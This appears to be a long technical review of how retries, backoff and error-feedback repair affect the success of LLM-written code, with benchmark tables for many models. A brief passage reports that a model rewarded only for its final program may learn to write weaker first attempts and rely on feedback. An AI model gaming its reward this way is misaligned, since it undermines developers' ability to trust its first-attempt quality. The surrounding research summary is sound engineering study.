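Each further attempt at a task cuts the probability that all attempts fail by the same factor, so that probability falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for individual maths problems but found that the average over all problems fell much more slowly, as a power law. They proved that this happens when enough tasks have success rates close to zero. If success rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts eventually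 shrinks in proportion to k^(−α).

At an exponent of α = 0.78, doubling the number of attempts removes about 42% of the remaining failures. Meir and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.34 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 164 short programming problems, which means doubling the attempts removes only about 21%.

### What repeated attempts achieve in practice

The best recent evidence comes from software development. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 tasks, each a chain of 20 change requests to a real Python project. Each agent made eight independent attempts at every chain, and an attempt succeeded if the final code passed every hidden test. The last column below gives the simple formula's prediction from the average rate.

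| Model | One attempt | At least one of eight | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 83.9% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 63.9% | 99.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 77.5% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 68.2% | 99.1% |

All ten agents failed on the same 19 chains in all eight attempts. The success rate of one attempt is also a poor predictor of how much more attempts will help. GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash have about the same success rate on one attempt, but with seven more, GPT-6 Astra completes roughly 23% of the chains it first failed and GLM-5.3-Flash completes 54%. GPT-6 Astra apparently fails on the same chains more consistently. A chain of 20 requests is much longer than a typical analysis step, so these percentages do not apply to pipelines, but they show that strong current models still have tasks on which retries rarely help.

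Older and smaller models show the same flattening. In 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of real software issues with one attempt. The simple formula predicts 58% after five attempts, but the model solved 29.6% and needed 250 attempts to reach 56%. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested small coding models on short Python tasks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 70.9% to 82.0% after eight blind retries. Across the study's models and retry methods, about half of the gain came by the second retry.

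*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) directly measured how often a retry succeeds. An agent fixed real Python bugs in 268 of 449 first attempts (60%). When it retried the failures without any memory of them, its success rates in three batches were 17%, 28% and 46%. The batches covered different projects, so the success rate of a retry can vary widely even for one agent doing one kind of work.

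#### Forecasting the curve

A team can estimate its own pass@k curve by running several attempts on a sample of tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) fits a beta distribution to the number of successes on each task and uses it to predict the results of far more attempts. On the paper's datasets, this was more accurate than extending a fitted power law. The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to repair.

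Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that *n* attempts per task generally cannot determine pass@k for any *k* above *n* without such an assumption, however many tasks there are. They illustrated this with data from Brown and colleagues, including a set of grade-school maths problems in which one problem had a success rate of 13 in 10,000 and all the others were above 20%. The fitted beta distribution understated the failure rate after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. A pipeline that allows five attempts per task can avoid this problem if its tests also run at least five attempts per task.

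#### Spreading a limited budget

When many separate tasks share one budget, the order of the attempts matters. Meir and colleagues compared retrying each task until it succeeds with giving every unsolved task one attempt per round. They proved that working in rounds solves more tasks for the same budget, because hard tasks don't use it up before easier ones are tried. With Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school maths, one full round solved 81% of the problems, while the same number of attempts solved only 34% when the model retried each problem until it succeeded.

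This is useful for a pipeline that has to analyse 500 independent files. It does not help with successive steps, because each step needs the output of the one before it. It also does not change how many tasks are solved if every task can use its full attempt budget.

### Slips, passing faults and persistent faults

The formulas work best for random errors by the model. Other failures come from the environment the program runs in, and writing a new program may not fix them.

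| Source of failure | Example | What helps | Effect of an immediate blind retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The model writes `total` instead of `totals` | A new program | Often fixes it |
| Passing fault | A data service refuses a request because of a rate limit | Waiting, then running the same program again | Often hits the same fault |
| Persistent fault | The input file is missing | Supplying the file or finding another source | Fails again |

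Attempts made during a temporary fault are not independent. If a service is down for a minute and the harness makes three attempts in ten seconds, all three fail for the same reason. Asking the model for a new program during the outage wastes money and may replace good code with worse code.

Blind retries cannot fix a fault that persists across attempts. If 10% of tasks need a file that does not exist, no number of blind retries can solve more than 90% of tasks. A package missing from the sandbox will also make every attempt fail if the step can only work with that package. But if the model happened to choose Polars when pandas would have worked, another attempt may choose pandas.

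*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested these differences by introducing faults into 30 tasks for four agents, which used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared with probability 0.5 on each retry. Missing files and denied permissions never cleared, but every task had an alternative route to the answer.

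The agents reached the correct answer in 55% to 60% of runs with temporary faults, although three retries would have cleared 87.5% of those faults. Some of the unsuccessful runs may have failed for other reasons, especially with the weaker models. When a resource could not be found, the agents succeeded in 59% of runs, where success required taking another route. Across all the persistent faults, including those that returned damaged data without an error message, runs in which the agent repeated a visibly failing call at most once were correct 45% of the time, compared with 11% when it repeated one three or more times. This does not prove that repetition caused the failures, because the first group includes runs in which no call visibly failed, and agents may have repeated calls most often when an alternative was hard to find.

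Models also differ in how they respond to a temporary fault. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents had to work out what a set of scrambled tools did. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated a call after 72% of timeouts, but GPT-OSS 20B never did. Weaker models often took a timeout as evidence that they had misunderstood the tool, and abandoned a correct idea. It is therefore safer for the harness to handle known temporary faults itself.

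Retry logs can be used to check whether failures are mostly random slips. If every task had the same success rate *p*, the average number of attempts per success would be 1/p, whatever the retry limit. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models generate random samples, resends the same prompt up to five times when an output is malformed. On its text and code tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed at least one resend in 10.9% of calls. With equal success rates, it would have averaged 1/0.891, or 1.12, attempts per valid output, but the average was 1.41. The failures were probably concentrated on certain prompts, which would be worth examining before raising the retry limit.

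### Waiting before trying again

Backoff means waiting before a retry, and usually waiting longer after each failure. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents based on small models, describes a common version in which the delay doubles each time:

delay = base × 2^(number of failures) × (1 + jitter)

With the default base of one second, the harness waits 2 seconds after the first failure and 4 after the second, before jitter. Further waits would be 8 and 16 seconds, up to a maximum of 30. The harness stops retrying immediately if it classifies an error as unrecoverable.

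Jitter is a random delay added before each retry to spread the retries out. Suppose 1,000 agents lose their connection to a database at the same moment. Without jitter, they all retry after exactly 2 seconds, and those that fail retry together 4 seconds later. If the database can handle only 200 requests at a time, each wave overloads it again.

Retries also multiply the load on a service. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests per second and normally receives 90. If it fails for a while and every client makes three attempts, the load can rise to 270 requests per second. When the original fault ends, the service can answer only 100 of these and rejects the rest. Clients retry many of the rejected requests, so the overload continues after the fault has ended. Nested retries increase the load further. If a program tries a download three times and the harness runs the program three times,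 one step can send nine requests.

Some retries are unsafe even after a wait. A timeout may mean that the request never arrived, or that the service completed it but the reply was lost. If the request added rows to a table, repeating it could add them twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that an agent that retried without checking the state of the outside system often repeated actions that had already succeeded, and that checking first reduced the problem.

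Another protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client sends with a request. If the service receives the same key again, it does not carry out the request twice. This works only if the retry uses the original key. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled the extra one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". The harness can prevent this mistake by storing the original key and attaching it to every retry.

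## How error feedback works, round by round

How much repair helps depends on whether the error report contains something the model did not already know.

Two methods established the usual form of repair. Self-Debug (Chen et al., 2023) gave a model its own program together with error messages, test results or an explanation of the code. Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) also had the model write a short reflection on each failure and added it to the next prompt. According to *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), one study from that period found that GPT-4 benefited substantially from repair, while GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse.

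### One repair step

The harness first captures the error. If the harness killed the program for running too long, there is no traceback, so it has to supply a message. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, used a fixed message to tell the model that its code had exceeded the time limit and ask for a faster algorithm.

The harness then trims the message, because the full traceback for the sales program also lists lines from inside pandas, which take up space and are not where the mistake is. But Python prints the name of the error last, so a harness that keeps only the beginning of a long message will lose `KeyError: 'region'`.

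Next, the harness combines the task, the failed program and the trimmed error into a new prompt. For the sales program it might look like this:

```
Compute total sales in euros for each region over FY2023 to FY2025
and print them as one JSON object. [descriptions of both files]

This program failed:
[the eight lines of code]

Error:
  File "step1.py", line 5, in <module>
    totals = sales.groupby(["region", "period"], as_index=False)["usd"].sum()
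KeyError: 'region'

Return a corrected program and nothing else.
```

Arimbur's prompts contained only the latest program and its error. Zhang and Kothari included the whole history, so the prompt for a tenth attempt contained nine failed programs and their error messages.

The wording of the repair prompt may also matter. Arimbur compared three versions on short Python problems, allowing up to two repairs. Repair raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 6.7 percentage points when the model only had to return a corrected function, 11.0 points when it first had to explain the bug, and 12.2 points when it had to reason through the error, its cause and the fix. Some of this difference may be noise, because the model's first-attempt score ranged from 81.1% to 84.1% across the three runs even though the first prompt was the same.

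Finally, the harness extracts the new program and runs it. Python stops at the first error, so one round may reveal only one mistake. If the model changes `region` to `Region` in line 5 but overlooks line 8, the second run will crash there with the same `KeyError`, and the repair will need another round.

### What the harness can send back

The table shows what six kinds of feedback would contain for two versions of the sales program. One version crashes because it groups by `region`, and the other runs but loses a year because the year labels in the two files differ.

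| Feedback | Program that crashes | Program that loses a year | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare failure notice | "The code is wrong" | "The code is wrong" | Knowing that the program failed |
| Traceback | Line 5, `KeyError: 'region'` | Nothing | One run |
| Compiler or static checker | Nothing, as the syntax is valid | Nothing | A tool for the language, but no run |
| Failing test values | No output to compare | Expected 270 for the North, got 180 | A test case with a known answer |
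| Execution trace | `sales` has the columns `Region`, `period`, `usd` | 6 rows before the join, 4 after it | A slower run and a longer prompt |
| Written diagnosis | "The column is called `Region`" | "`FY2025` does not match `FY25`" | Another model call, which may be wrong |

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these options on 572 faulty Python programs. Five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had one attempt to repair each program.

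| Feedback | Average share repaired |
|---|---|
| Bare failure notice | 53.1% |
| Report from the static checker pylint | 49.2% |
| Test output | 57.9% |
| Diagnosis by a model | 48.8% |
| Diagnosis by a model that had the correct solution | 62.9% |

The bare notice did nearly as well as the test output, so the models must have found many of the faults by rereading the program. The pylint report did worse than the bare notice. In one example, a function call had too many arguments, but pylint reported unused arguments elsewhere, and the repair left the faulty call in place. An uninformed diagnosis can also direct a model to the wrong part of the program. The informed diagnosis worked best of the five, but it depends on having the correct solution, which a pipeline in need of a repair would not have.

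*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Test output again ranked first and the bare notice second. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini 50 Java programs with logical faults. It repaired 43 after a bare notice and 41 after test output, not a significant difference. The Java tests checked only whether a condition was true, so a failure message may have contained little more than the bare notice. If a pipeline uses test failures as feedback, its tests should therefore print the expected and actual values.

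#### How much information a message can carry

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, explain these differences with information theory. If only one of 1,000 possible edits to a program is right, identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. A pass or fail result carries at most 1 bit. Testing a single edit yields only about 0.011 bits on average, because the edit will almost certainly fail and a failure rules out just one candidate.

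Richer feedback can carry more. For a given program and test, the location *L* of the fault determines the execution trace, the trace determines the output, and the output determines whether the test passes. Information can only be lost along this chain:

I(L; pass or fail) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

Here I(L; x) is the number of bits x provides about the fault's location. The inequality describes what the feedback contains, but a model may not be able to use all of it.

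An execution trace records the values of variables as the program runs. Without one, the model has to work out those values itself. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of getting 50 steps in a row right. Adnan and Kuhn wrote the recorded values into the program as comments. A simplified version for the program that loses a year would be:

```python
totals = sales.groupby(["Region", "period"], as_index=False)["usd"].sum()  # 6 rows
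totals = totals.merge(rates, on="period")                                  # 4 rows
```

In one experiment, four Qwen2.5 models from 2024 received traces of failing tests for tasks that ordinary repair had failed to solve. On 1,014 of these failures from BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, a new repair loop that showed one trace at a time solved 299, while six blind retries solved 227. Showing a trace for every failing test solved only 261, perhaps because the longer prompt distracted the models.

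Traces gave no advantage on competition problems. A trace can reveal a slip, such as a join that drops rows, because one of the recorded values looks wrong. But if the model has misinterpreted the task or chosen the wrong algorithm, every value may look correct to it.

### Seven models over five attempts

Arimbur measured repair on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP Sanitized (257 problems). Seven models from 2024 and 2025 each had up to five attempts per problem, including up to four repairs. The table shows the cumulative percentage of problems solved.

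| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | Two repairs | Four repairs | MBPP, first attempt | Two repairs | Four repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
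| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The first two repairs produced more than three quarters of the gain in every case.

Percentage-point gains are a poor measure of how well a model repairs its programs. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gained 9.8 points on HumanEval, or 16 problems each. But Llama had failed 54 problems at first and Gemini 22, so Llama repaired 30% of its failures and Gemini 73%.

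A large gain can also result from a weak first attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval partly because its reasoning text was sometimes mixed with its code, so the harness could not extract a clean program. Arimbur saw the same problem when switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 32B. The first-attempt score fell from 87.8% to 75.0% and the gain from repair rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points, but the final score fell from 92.7% to 89.0%. A better extraction method would have prevented some of these failures without any repair.

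### Why some errors are easier to repair

On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of assertion errors. Python raises an assertion error when a condition that should be true is false, which in these experiments usually meant that the program ran but returned the wrong answer to a test.

A message such as `NameError: name 'total' is not defined` identifies the undefined name and the line that uses it. The model can compare `total` with the names in its program, find `totals` and correct the name.

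An assertion error is much less helpful. A fault causes a wrong answer in three stages. The program runs the faulty line, the line produces a wrong value, and that value affects the output. A crash usually happens at the second stage, close to the fault. An assertion fails only after the third, and its traceback points to a line in the test, wherever the fault is. A test that checked the sales totals would fail after line 8 had printed them, although the program lost the missing year in line 6.

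The models repaired more assertion errors on MBPP, about 63%, probably because its programs are shorter and leave fewer places to look.

Zhang and Kothari found a similar pattern on 32 competition problems that models had often failed. In Python, the next round's program passed more tests, though not necessarily all of them, after 83% of runtime errors (24 of 29), 34% of wrong answers and 19% of timeouts. Timeouts were hard to repair because they often required a different algorithm, and nothing in the message indicated which one.

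Arimbur's harness took its error messages from the same tests that decided whether a problem was solved. In an analysis pipeline without such tests, many of the failures Arimbur recorded as assertion errors would be silent and would never trigger a repair.

### Languages and libraries the model knows poorly

Error messages should be most useful when the model understands the task but not the programming language. ABAP, the language of the business software company SAP, is a good test because little ABAP code is public. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 164 HumanEval problems to ABAP and added 16 database tasks. In August and September 2025, eight models each attempted every task ten times, with up to five repairs allowed. An SAP system checked each program and returned compiler messages or, if the program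 compiled, the results of failed tests.

| Model | First attempt | After one repair | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3% | 41.8% | 58.7% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.1% | 41.5% | 52.8% | 74.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.4% | 13.6% | 26.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 11.7% | 16.2% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 20.8% |

Llama 3.3 70B solved none of the ABAP tasks at the first attempt, although it solved 82.9% of the HumanEval problems in Python in Arimbur's experiment. It could evidently solve many of the problems but not write the solutions in valid ABAP. GPT-5's errors fit this explanation too, since 85% of its failed programs did not pass the syntax check. For such a program, the compiler's message supplies a missing fact about the language, such as that a variable needs a different declaration. In Python, a strong model already follows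 most of these rules, so more of its failures are logical mistakes, which error messages explain less well.

The gains in ABAP also continued for longer. GPT-5 still gained 2.9 points in the fifth repair round, perhaps because some programs had several language errors to fix. But feedback did not help with every task. After five repairs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved most tasks either in more than 90% of runs or in at most 10%. Qwen3-Coder started with a higher score than gpt-oss-120b but improved little, even though it had access to compiler messages.

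Data analysis often involves libraries that a model knows less well, such as plotting libraries. In *VisCoder*, Ni, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave models 175 plotting tasks, each with a preview of the data, and allowed up to three repairs. After repairs, the share of GPT-4o's programs that ran rose from 94.9% to 99.4% with Matplotlib, the most familiar library, and from 77.7% to 97.7% with Plotly. GPT-4o-mini also reached 97.7% with Plotly, but a model acting as judge rated only 67% of its charts as good matches for the task.

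Documentation can supply the same missing facts before the first error. ChatVis, a system that uses GPT-4o to write scripts for the scientific visualisation program ParaView, extracts each traceback and sends it back to the model. *ChatVis* (Peterka, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 20 tasks. With examples in the prompt and up to five rounds of correction, 70% of the scripts ran. When the system also retrieved passages from the ParaView documentation, 95% ran, and most needed only one round of correction. Without any of this support, 50% of the scripts from the best model, OpenAI's o1-pro, ran. The study has no result for GPT-4o on its own, so it does not show how much the correction loop contributed.

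### What before-and-after figures leave open

Comparing success before and after repair cannot separate the effect of the error message from that of the extra attempt. For example, if each program GPT-4o writes with Plotly has a 77.7% chance of running, the simple formula for blind retries predicts that 99.8% of tasks will succeed within four attempts. Blind retries would do worse than that because real tasks differ in difficulty, but they might still have reached the 97.7% that Ni and colleagues observed with repair.

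Extra attempts alone cannot explain some of the ABAP results, because some models exceeded the upper limit that the simple formula gives for blind retries. With a first-attempt rate of 1.4%, gpt-oss-120b could solve at most about 8% of tasks in six blind attempts, but it solved 46%. GPT-5 solved 77%, above its limit of 72%. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 75%, below its limit of 81%, so its figures alone do not show that feedback helped.

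Even where repair clearly helped, the model received both its failed program and the error message, and either could have caused the improvement. Separating their effects requires controlled comparisons, such as the blind-retry test that Arimbur ran with four of the seven models.

### Training models to use feedback

Developers can also train a model on failed programs and their errors, most simply by showing it examples of successful corrections. Ni and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5-Coder models on about 200,000 examples, including 45,000 conversations in which faulty Python code was revised after feedback. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of Plotly programs that ran at the first attempt rose from 27.4% to 60.6%. Three repairs then added only 4 percentage points. Most of the training examples were plotting programs, so the benefit may have come mainly from those.

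Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the programs it writes that pass tests. *MURPHY* (2025) extends this method to repair. The model writes several programs for a task, receives the errors from those that fail, and writes several repairs for each failed program. If a repair succeeds, training also rewards the failed program that led to it. With models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, *MURPHY* raised success rates by up to 6 points over earlier methods that trained on several rounds of feedback.

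A model rewarded only for its final or best program may learn to write weaker first programs and rely on the feedback, according to *MusaCoder* (2026), a project on generating code for graphics processors. The project therefore trains its model with a reward based mainly on the first program.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use error messages to improve the first program directly. After a failure, the same model reads the error and recalculates the probability of each token in its original program. Training then moves the model towards these new probabilities. The signal for each token is:

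log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

In the earlier sampling example, the model wrote `region` with probability 0.73 and `Region` with probability 0.27. Suppose that after reading the `KeyError`, it would assign them 0.10 and 0.90. The signal is about −2.0 for `region` and +1.2 for `Region`, so training makes the mistake less likely. A pass-or-fail reward would apply the same signal to every token in the program, including the correct ones.

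On recent competition problems, this method brought the small model Qwen3-8B to 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for a strong version of standard reinforcement learning. It also matched the standard method's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs.

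## Whether the error message or the extra attempt does the work

The fair comparison for repair is an equal number of blind retries, because they supply the extra attempts without the error message.

Whether repair appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. In July 2026, Verma tested a small coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on short Python problems. The model solved 56.6% at the first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight repairs, an apparent gain of 12.2 percentage points. But it solved 74.9% with up to eight blind retries, so repair did worse than simply asking again.

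The blind retries must use random sampling, not greedy decoding. The comparison also depends on whether the two methods get the same number of attempts or the same number of tokens, because each repair usually uses more tokens than a blind retry due to its longer prompt.

### An early comparison with equal budgets

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made this comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. For each problem, a model wrote several first programs and then one or more repairs of each program that failed. The researchers compared the success rate with pass@k for the same total number of independent programs, counting both first programs and repairs.

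On 300 programming challenges, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well with ten first programs and one repair of each as it did with 20 independent programs. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, it did only 0.97 times as well as with 22 independent programs. A larger set of first programs is more likely to include one that needs only a small repair.

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were poor at explaining their own mistakes. When human programmers explained the faults in GPT-4's programs instead, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

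### The Eurostat experiment

Necula's September 2026 experiment is the most relevant to data analysis. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 30 questions about seven Eurostat datasets, such as how far female unemployment exceeded male unemployment, or what share of a country's GDP went on household consumption. It answered each question three times under each of four conditions, for 90 runs per condition and 360 in total. The conditions and questions ran in random order, so a slow or faulty hour on the server would not have affected one condition more than the others.

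| Condition | Attempts allowed | Execution success | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1 | 78.9% | 27.8% |
| Task and metadata card | 1 | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| Task and metadata card, with repair | 3 | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| Task and metadata card, with blind retries | 3 | 96.7% | 76.7% |

The metadata card had almost no effect on whether programs ran, but it raised correctness by 23.3 points. The number of runs that selected the wrong data fell from 39 to 4.

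Repair and blind retries each gave 69 correct answers out of 90. In 12 cases only the repair run was correct, and in another 12 only the blind-retry run was. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12.2 points in favour of blind retries to 13.3 points in favour of repair, so either method could have a moderate advantage that the experiment was too imprecise to detect.

#### Where the 25.6 points came from

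Both conditions with three attempts beat the single attempt with metadata by 25.6 points, or 23 answers. Necula attributes this gain to the larger attempt budget, but further attempts account for only part of it, because the harness made them only after a detected failure, which happened in 20 runs with repair and 15 with blind retries. Subtracting the answers that became correct on further attempts gives the number that were correct on the first attempt.

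| | Single attempt | Repair | Blind retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the first attempt | 46 | 55 | 59 |
| Correct after a further attempt | none allowed | 14 | 10 |
| Total correct, out of 90 | 46 | 69 | 69 |

Further attempts therefore added about 16 points with repair and 11 with blind retries. The remaining 10 and 14 points came from first attempts, which the attempt budget cannot have affected because the model received the same prompt in all three conditions.

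The gap between 46 and 59 is most likely due to chance. If the 90 runs in each condition were independent, it would be about two standard errors, which is unusual for identical prompts but not extraordinary, especially for the largest of three possible gaps. The experiment's best estimate is therefore that two further attempts add 11 to 16 points, well below the headline figure.

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, avoided this problem by measuring repair within a single run. Models had to turn 1,534 questions into database queries, and the study credited repair only when the first query failed to run and the repaired query gave the right answer. By this measure, repair added 1.2 to 3.7 points for a range of Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 models, all from 2024. With the Llama models, sending the same prompt again changed whether the answer was right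 for at least 1.8% to 3.7% of questions. In a comparison between separate runs, this variation could easily have been mistaken for the effect of repair.

#### One forbidden import

In the Eurostat experiment, 21 of the 90 programs generated with metadata and a single attempt did not run successfully, 15 of them because they imported `sys`, a standard Python module that the static checker prohibited. Two thirds of the programs that ran successfully were correct. If the same had been true of the 15 rejected programs, a single attempt would have scored about 62% instead of 51%. Permitting the import, or clearly ruling it out in the prompt, might have achieved much of what the retries did.

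The error message did help programs run. All 20 failed runs in the repair condition eventually produced a valid output, compared with 13 of 15 in the blind-retry condition. In the other two, the checker rejected the final program for importing `sys`, which the model could have removed if it had seen the error message.

The error message had little visible effect on correctness. Repair turned 70% of its failed runs into correct answers, and blind retries turned 67%. But these percentages come from only 35 runs, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 28 points in favour of blind retries to 35 in favour of repair. The experiment shows that most recoveries don't need a message, but it is too small to show how much a message adds to a retry.

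### How a failed program affects the next one

The failed program in a repair prompt may itself do harm. Verma separated its effect from that of the error message with four retry conditions. The experiment used 378 short Python problems and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models from 2024. After a failure, the harness sent one of the following:

- the original prompt alone, as a blind retry
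- the prompt, the failed program and a notice that it was wrong
- the prompt, the failed program and the test output, with the failing input and the expected and actual values
- the same test output, with an instruction to diagnose the failure before rewriting the program

All retries used a temperature of 0.8. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within eight retries.

| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
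|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no retries | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Blind retry | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Failed program, test output and diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Compared with blind retries, showing the model its failed program with only a notice that it had failed lowered the success rate by 6.1 points for the smallest model and 6.9 points for the next. Replacing the notice with real test output added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points across the three sizes, none of them statistically significant. At 7B, the differences from blind retries were small enough to be due to chance.

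Blind retries also used the fewest output tokens at every model size. At 7B, the diagnosis condition solved 0.8 points more than blind retries but used 2.5 times as many tokens.

#### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, a model's tendency to repeat a failed program nearly unchanged after being shown it. For the sales program that loses a year, an anchored reply might rename a variable but leave the faulty join alone. A new program written from the original prompt could make the same mistake, but it might match the years differently.

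To measure anchoring, Verma compared the text of each program with the one before it and counted a pair as nearly identical if the similarity score was above 0.95. When the model saw its failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. Asking for a diagnosis first reduced anchoring somewhat. At 3B and 7B, this condition did best of the three that showed the failed program.

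Verma also tested whether longer prompts distracted the models. Adding two solved examples from other problems, which contained a similar amount of code, made no significant difference to first attempts, so the harm seems to come from the model's own failed program.

The harm appeared in more than one model family. The failed program and notice lowered DeepSeek-Coder's score by 13.8 points at 1.3B and 4.5 points at 6.7B. Across six configurations, the loss was smaller when the model's first-attempt score was higher, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma concludes that anchoring does less harm when the first program is better.

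Part of this correlation arises because weak models fail more problems, so any harm to their retries affects a larger share of the total. Dividing the loss by the number of first-attempt failures gives 17% for both DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, although their first-attempt scores were 20% and 60%. The harm per failure is clearly lower only for the two strongest models, at 11% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and about 6% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The penalty could therefore plausibly be small or absent in much stronger models, but the data don't cover them.

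#### A message that only undoes the harm

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and found more value in the content of the message. The experiment covered 290 cases in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. Each method then had four more attempts.

| Added to the prompt | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind retry) | 26 |
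| Failed program alone | 8 |
| Failed program and generic filler | 11 |
| Failed program and facts from the test run | 26 |

The filler had the same layout as the real facts, so the difference between 11 and 26 suggests that the models used the content. But even with the real facts, repair only matched blind retries. The evidence that content helps is also fragile, because the advantage over filler reversed in a small separate sample. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) fine-tuned models of this size on errors and found no advantage attributable to the errors' content.

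### Stronger models and the temperature problem

Arimbur's results, published in April 2026, look more favourable to repair. Four models attempted each of the 164 HumanEval problems with up to four repairs, and separately by writing five independent programs.

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with independent programs | Tokens, repair | Tokens, independent programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
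| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

The weakest model did better with independent programs than with repair, while the three stronger models did at least as well with repair. Arimbur concludes that error messages help more as models get better at understanding them.

However, repair ran at temperature 0 and the independent programs at 0.8, so the error message was not the only difference between the two methods. A higher temperature makes extra attempts more useful but may make each program slightly worse. Repair at temperature 0 could also get stuck, because each prompt contained only the latest program and its error. If the model returned that program unchanged, the next prompt would be the same, and the loop would probably repeat until the budget ran out. The temperature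 difference could therefore have favoured either method. Arimbur acknowledges the problem and leaves a test of repair at a higher temperature to future work.

The token comparison is also flawed because the repair loop stopped at its first success, while the other method always generated all five programs. If Llama 3.3 70B solved 83% of the problems with its first program, as it did in the main repair experiment, a blind-retry loop that stopped at the first success would have needed at most 1.7 programs per problem on average, or about 78,000 tokens. That is less than the 112,000 tokens used for repair. Verma's loops all stopped at the first success, and blind retries used fewer tokens than repair.

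Repair still leads by four problems with Llama 3.3 70B and six with Llama 4 Scout. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because the first-attempt score of Llama 3.3 70B varied by five problems between runs with the same prompt. The results are consistent with Verma's finding that the disadvantage of repair shrinks in better models.

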